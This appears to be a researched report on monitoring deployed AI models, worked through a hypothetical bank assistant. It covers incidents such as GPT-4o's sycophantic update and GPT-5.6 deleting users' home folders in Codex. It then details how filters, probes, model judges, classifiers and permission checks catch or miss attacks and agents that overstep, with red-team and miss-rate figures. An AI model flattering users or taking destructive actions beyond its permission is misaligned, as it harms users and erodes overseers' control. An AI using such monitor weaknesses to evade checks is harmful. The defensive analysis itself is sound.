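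The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had expected this update to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so it promised to announce small updates too.

### Anthropic's serving faults

In August 2025, some of Anthropic's customers began to get worse answers because of faults in the software that ran the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults that overlapped in time.

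**Misrouted requests.** On 5 August the software began sending 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for prompts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent.

About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even if only 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 has a 30 per cent chance of at least one misrouting, assuming each request is independent. The actual requests weren't independent because the software tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some customers got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was much rarer on Amazon's Bedrock, where it peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

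**Stray characters.** From 25 August, a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips caused models to occasionally assign a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an early notice in which Anthropic blamed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 on a release of its serving software. The dates match those of this fault, so Anthropic seems to have removed it from one model five days before another. Willison also says that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, which makes real declines easier to dismiss.

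Before drawing a token, Anthropic's software discards the least likely ones. On TPUs, it used a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, so the software could discard the most probable token. In the bank's example, it would discard the correct fee of "10", and the customer would read "15" or "25".

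In December 2024, Anthropic saw top tokens disappear and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they thought was the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug. That bug depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

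Customers started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its normal checks include benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. The tests it ran didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final result can miss an error that the model corrects.

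Privacy rules also slowed the investigation because they limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The symptoms varied by model and platform, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the routing change it had made that day.

On 9 September, 35 days after the misrouting began, Anthropic published the dates of two of the faults in its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. It had corrected the routing on 4 September but didn't finish deploying the fix to its own platforms and Google's cloud service until 16 September. Anthropic promised remedies that included more sensitive tests, continuous testing on production servers, and tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing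 privacy. It also added tests for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

### Claude Code's regressions

Claude Code, an agent that reads, edits and runs code, got worse in March and April 2026 after Anthropic changed the software and instructions around its models. The models' weights stayed the same (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026).

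On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic knew from internal tests that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and considered the loss acceptable. Many users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

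Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to it when making later edits. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep clearing it on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and chose tools oddly. The missing text also prevented the software from reusing cached prompts, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

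Human reviewers, automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and employees' own use of the program all missed this bug. An unrelated display change had hidden it in most command-line sessions, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The company considered resumed sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

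Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not find it. But Anthropic did not release Opus 4.7 until 16 April, six days after fixing the bug.

Anthropic added the brevity instruction to the system prompt with Opus 4.7. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic found the 3 per cent drop only when it ran broader ablation tests during its investigation, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. The 3 per cent figure comes from a single evaluation, so it doesn't measure how much worse customers' programs became.

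Anthropic says users made it possible to find these problems by submitting feedback or posting reproducible examples. It promised more prompt tests and gradual rollouts. It also promised to have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code and to give its code reviewer more context.

On 2 April, five days before the first reversal, one customer published evidence of a decline from her own logs. Stella Laurenzo, AMD's director of AI, had analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. *AMD Director Documents Claude Code's Decline* reports that Claude Code was reading existing code before editing it about a third as often as it had previously, and rewriting whole files twice as often. Counts like these can reveal a change in behaviour without anyone grading answers.

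They are less useful for finding the cause. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that one update discussed in the analysis had hidden the model's reasoning but hadn't reduced it. In another case, Cherny read five transcripts that users had submitted. The effort setting was high throughout, but the model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. Anthropic's published account doesn't include that feature among its three causes.

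### Days for quality, minutes for outages

The table compares the seven faults. The number of days in the repair column runs from the start of the fault.

| Fault | Traffic affected | Began | Recognised | Repaired | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Probably nearly all GPT-4o conversations in ChatGPT | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | About 29 April (5 days) | Early usage, user feedback and internal signals |
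| Misrouted requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August 2025 | Late August or early September | 4 September (30 days) | Persistent complaints |
| Stray characters | No share given | 25 August 2025 | By 28 August for Opus 4.1 | 2 September (8 days) | Not stated separately; users reported poor answers |
| Missing tokens | No share given | 25 or 26 August 2025 | By 4 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5 (about 10 days), 12 September for Opus 3 (about 18) | Observation of Haiku 3.5, then complaints about Opus 3 |
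| Lower reasoning effort | Claude Code users who kept the default | 4 March 2026 | Small loss known before release | 7 April (34 days) | Complaints |
| Discarded reasoning | Sessions resumed after more than an hour | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | 10 April (15 days) | Complaints |
| Brevity instruction | Claude Code with three models | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April (4 days) | Broader tests during the investigation |

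Companies detect outages much faster. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that about 10 per cent of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, and that the company announced an investigation six minutes later. In February, OpenAI (2026) resolved a shortage of computing capacity within about 105 minutes. Claude Fable 5.2 began returning errors in November, and Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a fix six minutes after the first public notice.

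Software can count failed requests because they return error codes, but a flattering or forgetful answer is returned as a successful response. Size also explains some of the difference, since the June outage was much larger than the misrouting was in its early weeks. But the GPT-4o update reached most of its users at once, and OpenAI still took about three days to recognise the problem.

These delays aren't a reliable guide to how long detection usually takes. They come from two companies' accounts of their own mistakes, which became public because many people noticed them. The cases exclude faults that tests caught before release, so they can't be used to judge how often testing works. They also exclude faults that nobody noticed, which last longest. Faults that users can recognise are overrepresented, so the cases aren't evidence that complaints usually work better than monitoring.

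### What might have worked sooner?

Neither company has published the data needed to replay these incidents with different monitoring, so the answers below are inferences from how each fault behaved.

| Fault | Drift measure | Model judge on sampled traffic | Continuous production test | In-line check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Possibly, by tracking praise and agreement | Probably, with a specific rule | Probably, with suitable cases | Unlikely |
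| Misrouted requests | Yes, by counting requests per server type | Unlikely at 0.8%, probably at 16% | Yes, if it covered each server type | Possibly, as a check on routing |
| Stray characters | Probably, by counting unexpected scripts | Probably | Possibly | Probably for foreign scripts |
| Missing tokens | Unlikely | Possibly | Probably, with an exact calculation for comparison | Unlikely |
| Lower reasoning effort | No new information | It might have shown the cost to users sooner | No new information | No |
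| Discarded reasoning | Probably, from cache use in resumed sessions | Possibly, if it graded whole sessions | Yes, if it included idle sessions | Possibly, by checking the conversation history |
| Brevity instruction | It would show shorter answers, not worse ones | Possibly, with a large sample | Probably, with broader cases | Unlikely |

A judge could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy if its grading rule had covered it. For example, if a customer tells the bank's assistant that he will pay his rent with credit card cash advances for the next six months, a useful rule would fail any answer that praises the plan without mentioning the interest. A judge told only to pick the better answer might favor agreeable answers, as users do. The same test cases would have worked before release, so catching this fault didn't require live monitoring.

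The misrouting shows that sampling can miss a serious fault when it affects few requests. If answers normally fail 2 per cent of the time, but 22 per cent of the time on the wrong servers, misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests raises the overall failure rate only to 2.16 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a perfect grader would need about 125,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it. If 16 per cent of requests are misrouted, the overall rate is 5.2 per cent and about 530 answers from each period are enough.

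If the supplier knows which server produced each answer, it can compare the groups directly, and about 40 graded answers from each would be enough. It could also skip the grading and count how many ordinary prompts went to servers meant for long prompts. The bank couldn't do either, because it doesn't see which of the supplier's servers handles its requests.

Running tests on the live service, as Anthropic has promised, wouldn't automatically solve this. If the bank's 500 nightly questions went through the same routing, 0.8 per cent of them, or about four, would reach the wrong servers. At the failure rates above, those four would add less than one failure a night. The supplier has to deliberately send test questions to every type of server.

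An in-line check looks most promising for the stray characters. A simple filter can stop Thai text in an answer about card fees, provided it allows for customers who write in Thai or want a translation. A filter for sycophancy would be much harder to write, since a single friendly answer may be reasonable and the fault lies in a tendency across many conversations.

The bill might have been the best clue to the bug that discarded reasoning. Sessions resumed after an hour kept missing the cache, while new sessions didn't, so comparing the two groups would have narrowed the search considerably. A continuous test could also have caught the bug, but only if it had been designed to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it for several turns.

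With the brevity instruction, the problem was test coverage and sample size. If the 3 per cent drop means three percentage points, the bank's 500-question test would miss it almost half the time under the assumptions used earlier. More live monitoring wouldn't necessarily find such a drop faster than a larger test before release.

### Incidents since July 2026

Some later incidents had different causes, and much less about them is public. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted people's files while working in Codex, its coding agent. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said this happened most often when users had given the agent full access without automatic review or a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what it can change. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model would mistakenly delete the user's home folder. A daily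 quality score could help prevent a repeat, but only a restriction or check before the command ran could have saved the files.

The same month, OpenAI reduced how much text GPT-5.6 Sol could handle in Codex. *The Context Window Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the usable input fell by 26.9 per cent, from 353,400 to 258,400 tokens, on 13 July without advance notice. A customer can detect such a change by checking a published limit or sending a long prompt, without judging the quality of any answer. Finding out whether it made long programming sessions worse would still require comparing the results.

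On 27 October OpenAI opened an API incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). The first notice listed three affected components and mentioned a potential issue, but gave no cause, symptoms or share of traffic affected. A bank using the model would have known to look for problems, but not what kind.

Companies that use a supplier's models have also published incident reports, but the available examples concern failed requests. StackGuardian's *Degraded AI Features Due to AI Provider Service Disruption* (2026) describes errors, delays and incomplete outputs on 16 June after a supplier's error rate rose. In November 2025, an overloaded supplier caused intermittent errors in incident.io's chat assistant, which drafts updates and summaries for teams handling technical problems. The company's *Degraded performance with @incident chat* (2025) records that ordinary typed commands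 kept working.

Laurenzo's audit is closer to what the bank would need to detect a decline in quality, because it used a customer's own records. Such records matter even more when nobody reads each answer. InfoQ quotes a Claude Code user who said quality drops were obvious in interactive work but went unnoticed in automated pipelines until three tasks later.

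## How do real-time checks work, and what do they cost?

An in-line check can stop a single harmful answer or action, which a daily failure rate can't do. The bank's assistant has several of these checks, and even an ordinary request passes through all of them.

### One request, several checks

A customer writes that his landlord has changed banks. He wants to pay this month's $900 rent to the account in an attached letter, which is forged.

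The input filter runs first and checks for attempts to break the assistant's rules and requests for other people's data. The message contains neither, so it goes through.

Next, the bank's software limits what the assistant can retrieve. The account-search tool searches only the logged-in customer's accounts, whatever input the model sends. This is safer than an instruction in the system prompt, which the model might not follow. The software also scans attachments and retrieved pages for prompt injection, which is text written to give the model new instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar scan, which adds a warning to suspicious text before the model reads it. The bank's scan is not designed to catch the forged letter, which contains a false account number but no instructions.

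The model drafts a reply offering to set up the payment, and the output filter passes it. The model then generates the payment command. Because the payee is new, the bank's rules require the customer to confirm on a separate screen, which shows the amount and the account holder's name. The software takes these details from the command and the bank's records, so the assistant's description can't affect them. The name isn't the landlord's, so the software holds the payment and refers the case to an employee, who phones the customer.

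| Check | Information it has | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The message and attachment | The assistant's answer; who really wrote the letter |
| Limits on retrieved data | The requested records and the text of each page | Whether ordinary-looking text is true |
| Output filter on a partial answer | The sentences so far | How the answer will end |
| Output filter on a complete answer | The whole answer | Facts that are in neither the answer nor the filter's own data |
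| Approval of a tool call | The command, the payee and the customer's limits | What several commands add up to, unless it keeps a running total |

The bank releases most answers unchanged. If an answer contains a stray card number, the software can redact the number and release the rest. The software refuses a request for someone else's balance. It makes sense to refer cases like the rent payment to an employee, who can get information that the software can't.

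### Filtering an answer as it appears

An output filter has the most context when it waits for the complete answer, but the customer has to wait too. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a filter that checks one sentence at a time, gives formulas for the total time. Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, v the model's speed in tokens per second, M the number of sentences and D the time for one check:

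- One check at the end: N/v + D
- A pause for a check after every sentence: N/v + M × D
- Checks that run while the model writes the next sentence: N/v + D, if each check finishes before that sentence does

SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check, and the average answer in its tests has 160 tokens in 16 short sentences or fragments. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and pauses for a check after each sentence, the answer takes 3.78 seconds. It takes 3.24 seconds if the filter checks the whole answer once at the end, or if it checks each sentence while the model writes the next. Checking during writing lets the customer start reading after about a quarter of a second, instead of waiting for the whole answer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains that if a filter is slower than the model, the text appears at the filter's pace.

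Partial answers are easier to misjudge than complete ones. A filter might react to the words "send us your PIN" before the model finishes a warning about messages that ask for it. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares filters on 300 responses in which people had marked the first unsafe word. Two existing filters tended to cut the answer off before that word. A filter can also react too late, and it can't take back a sentence the customer has already read.

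### Rules, classifiers, judges and probes

| Checker | How it works | Speed and cost | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Compares text or a value with a pattern, list or limit | Almost instant and nearly free | Misses cases that its author didn't foresee |
| Small trained classifier | Learns from labelled examples | Often tens of milliseconds | Unreliable on subjects missing from its examples |
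| Model judge | Follows written instructions to assess the text | Usually the slowest and most expensive | Verdicts can vary, and general models may lack specialist knowledge |
| Probe | Reads the activations, the numbers that the main model computes as it processes each token | Very little extra computation | Can stop working properly when the main model changes |

A probe is a very small classifier that takes little extra computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. The bank can't access those activations in a rented model, so it depends on the supplier for this kind of check. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that probes are tied to a specific version of a model, so the supplier also has to retest them after every update.

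In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with model judges at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their error score weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, had an error score of 2.0 per cent. The researchers' chosen probe scored 2.6 per cent at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

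The probe's design strongly affected how many attacks it missed. A simple probe missed 99 per cent of attacks in long prompts because it averaged its scores over the whole prompt, which diluted a short harmful request. The chosen probe used the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens and missed 3 per cent. Disguised attacks were harder for both the judge and the chosen probe to detect. On one set written by another model, the judge missed 21 per cent and the chosen probe missed 42 per cent.

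The researchers then sent the judge only the cases where the probe was unsure, about 8 per cent. This combination had a lower error score than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes into live versions of Gemini.

A probe can also detect more harmful content than a judge. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from sessions with AI agents. It detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 per cent for a judge based on the Kimi K3 model. The judge was a general-purpose model that got one attempt at each passage, while the probe was trained and tested on the same kind of labels, which another language model produced with a much longer procedure. On short, isolated requests, the judges did better than the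 probe when the limit on false alarms was strict.

The probe flagged 5.4 per cent of the harmless sessions in the main test, but only 0.56 per cent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A supplier's false-alarm rate may therefore be a poor guide to the rate among the bank's own customers.

Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slowed a server with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared the model's four graphics chips, output fell by 4.8 per cent and the typical wait for the first token rose from 0.29 to 0.39 seconds. With a fifth chip for the probe, output fell by only 0.6 per cent. The paper's summary gives this lower figure, but the extra chip means a quarter more hardware.

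### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the bank's conversations is harmful, for example because someone is trying to take over another person's account. With 100,000 conversations a day, that makes 10 harmful ones. A filter catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest:

- Harmful conversations caught: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- Harmless conversations flagged: 0.005 × 99,990 ≈ 500
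- Share of flags that are right: 9.5 / (9.5 + 500) ≈ 1.9 per cent

The filter is accurate, but about 98 per cent of its flags are wrong because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. For the same reason, the model judge's raw failure rate was too high when the bank scored live answers.

A second, slower check can examine the 510 flagged conversations before the bank blocks anything. Say it recognises 90 per cent of the harmful ones. If it wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the harmless ones, only 10 harmless customers a day are blocked. But it may be confused by the same things as the first filter, such as a customer who innocently asks how account fraud works. The last column assumes that it wrongly confirms 20 per cent:

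| Per day | First filter only | Second check, 2% error | Second check, 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations blocked | 9.5 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 2% | 46% | 8% |

The second check also lets through about one harmful conversation a day that the first had caught. The bank can offset this by making the first filter more sensitive, because a false alarm there now delays the customer by a few seconds instead of causing a refusal. If employees did the second check and spent two minutes on each flag, it would take 17 hours of work a day.

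A filter's flags are more often correct where harm is more common. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* says the company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules. If 1 in 100 conversations in such a group were harmful, about two-thirds of the flags from even the bank's unchanged filter would be correct.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented filters of this kind. They are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about allowed and forbidden content, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

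*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version needed 23.7 per cent more computation than the model alone and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 live conversations. At the bank, the same rise in the refusal rate would mean 380 extra refusals a day.

The successor works in two stages. A probe checks every exchange while the model writes and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both results. Both stages assess an answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless out of context. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran this system on live traffic in shadow mode for a month. The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 per cent. The system used 3.5 per cent as much computation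 as the previous generation of classifiers.

The paper compares the 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, which exaggerates the improvement. When the researchers rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of live traffic.

Hired testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the new system. They found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding no more than one at that rate. The new system is probably stronger, but the difference could be luck. No attack got detailed answers to all eight test questions. These figures don't measure what share of harmful requests the system catches in live use, because nobody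 knows how many it misses.

The number of false alarms also depends on how cautious a company is. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were very likely harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" set it off. The system sent blocked questions to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills, rather than refusing them, which made false alarms less disruptive for users. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained filter that reduced switches to Opus 5 by about 85 per cent in the company's tests.

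### Limits on what an agent can do

A wrong sentence can be corrected later, but a payment to a fraudster may be gone for good. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the level of oversight to an action's impact, and choosing reversible actions where possible, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message. The bank might set these rules:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Show a balance | Automatic, for the logged-in customer only |
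| Freeze a card | Automatic, because the customer can reverse it |
| Pay a known payee | Automatic up to 200 dollars a day |
| Pay a new payee or a larger amount | The customer confirms on the bank's own screen |
| Close an account | An employee approves |
| Open another customer's account | Never |

The payment limit applies to the daily total, since otherwise the assistant could make five payments of 200 dollars without asking for approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that a person who approves actions one at a time can't tell what their combined effect will be.

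Fixed rules don't work as well for an agent that can run almost any command, so Claude Code's auto mode uses a model as a judge. Safe actions, such as reading a file, need no check. For riskier actions, the judge gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. The judge first gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

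In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent and the full system only 0.4 per cent. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, which found a miss rate of 81 per cent.

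Automatic suspension limits the damage when an agent keeps trying actions that have been blocked. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, the program ends. The bank could use a similar rule for each conversation and another for the whole service. If the assistant usually has 20 blocked payments an hour and suddenly has 200, the software could switch off the payment tool for everyone until an employee finds the cause.

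### People who approve and people who watch

The November framework from the OCC, a US bank regulator, distinguishes two roles for people, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human "in the loop" approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

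People who have to approve many harmless actions often approve dangerous ones too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. At one point the researchers replaced the command in an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

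Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. But real users aren't very selective either, since they approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts.

People did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. Judging by the paper's figures, approving each action individually blocked roughly 60 per cent of the unwanted actions, model review 54 per cent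 and standing rules 40 per cent.

The two studies' results probably differ largely because of how often problems occurred. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to the bank's situation. The standing rules did badly mainly because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked.

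Some users stop reading approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 of the 105, including some of the 80, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear, for example because a short command ran code hidden in a script.

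Asking a reviewer less often may therefore be safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 decisions. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. This result depends on a rate of fatigue that Turan assumed and didn't measure in real people. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) adds, based on another simulation, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

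Better approval prompts may help too. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, reviewers who got a summary of the consequences approved fewer unsafe actions than those who got a log with the same evidence, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

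People don't always watch agents closely, and they can miss faults even when they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that 40.2 per cent of surveyed software practitioners let agents run with little active monitoring. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's work, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people usually found the defect as on the other tasks.

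Experienced users interrupt Claude Code in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to Anthropic's usage data, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The data don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

A watcher also needs time to act. If the bank's payment tool finishes in a third of a second, nobody watching can stop a payment. The bank could hold payments to new payees for ten minutes so that an employee can cancel them before they become irreversible.

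### Near-real-time monitoring

Some harm becomes visible only across several conversations. Suppose 12 customers in ten minutes ask to pay rent to the same new account. Each request may pass every in-line check, especially if a fraudster has opened the account under a plausible name. A monitor that groups payments by recipient would detect the pattern in time to protect the next customer.

The alert has to reach someone who can act on it. The bank could send suspected fraud to the fraud team, blocked answers to the engineers and possible data leaks to the security team. The employee on duty should be able to switch off the payment tool without asking a manager, because a needless ten-minute stop costs less than a missed fraud. Switching it back on could require a second person. If nobody responds to a serious alert within five minutes, the software can suspend the tool automatically. In the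 literature that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, tools largely automate detection and alerts, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a large system of this kind for training and testing the company's own models. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

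An hour is too long for some of the bank's risks. Its assistant would handle about 4,200 more conversations in that time, so the bank would still need in-line limits on payments.

### When the checker fails

A filter can crash, time out or return nonsense. The bank has to decide in advance whether the assistant should then continue without it (fail open) or stop (fail closed). The assistant could reasonably keep answering questions about opening hours with prewritten answers, but payments should wait until the filter works again. Yan's permission software refers the decision to the user whenever its classifier fails or has low confidence, which is safe only if the user reads the request.

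*Undercurrent* (2026) sets design goals for a system that runs two kinds of probe on live models. In-line probes can stop a request before the next token. Background probes only report, so by default a slow one should lose some data instead of delaying the answer. The goals also include making the effects of a failed or timed-out probe explicit and limited.

A filter that never runs is harder to notice than one that crashes, because it produces no errors and no complaints about refusals. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking classifiers were inactive on those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The bank can guard against this by regularly sending a test message that the filter must block. It should also compare the number of answers released with the number of filter decisions on every route into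 the service. That comparison would have shown the gap on the first day if the contractors' chats had produced millions of answers and no filter decisions.

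## Is real-time oversight essential?

Much of the support for monitoring generative AI in real time comes from companies that sell the tools for it. Real-time monitoring is the dominant approach in the 50 sources on generative AI reviewed by Naveed and colleagues, but 33 of those sources are tool websites. The trade press makes similar claims. PYMNTS's *Banks Can’t Outsource Judgment to Algorithms* reports that supervisors increasingly expect banks to monitor their AI and cloud suppliers on an ongoing basis, and calls this an extension into "real-time supervision", although ongoing monitoring could just as well mean a monthly report.

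The strict claim worth testing is that every generative system needs in-line checks, or at least monitoring within minutes, because it is generative.

### What regulators ask for

US bank regulators don't require real-time oversight. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, three agencies tie the frequency of monitoring partly to a model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model, for example the size of the loan portfolio it covers. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and managing financial risk generally carries more weight than most other purposes. The bank uses its scorecard to decide who gets a loan, so the scorecard is material. For an immaterial model, the agencies accept that a bank may do no more than keep it on a list, track its performance and watch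 for conditions that would make it material.

The assistant falls outside SR 26-2 because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving. They still expect banks to determine the controls for such tools through their own risk management. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will ask banks how they monitor and test generative AI despite the exclusion. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office judged the predecessor of SR 26-2 to be legally a rule, although regulators had issued it as guidance.

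The examiner framework that the OCC published in November 2026 does cover the assistant. Following an executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework mentions that "in-line real time observability" may address both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. This is a weak endorsement, because the OCC wrote "may" and because, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports, the framework sets no expectations for banks and doesn't require them to assess themselves by it.

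Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to actively collect and review data on how the system performs in use, and to respond to the findings, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72* explains. Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents. Neither article requires a provider to check each output before a user sees it. Article 14 comes closer to real-time oversight by requiring that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use and to interrupt it.

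If the bank lent in Europe, its credit-scoring model would carry the heavier monitoring duty, even though it is the older and simpler of the two systems. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, but not answering questions about card fees. The heavier duty would apply only if a plain logistic regression counts as an AI system under the Act, which is open to dispute.

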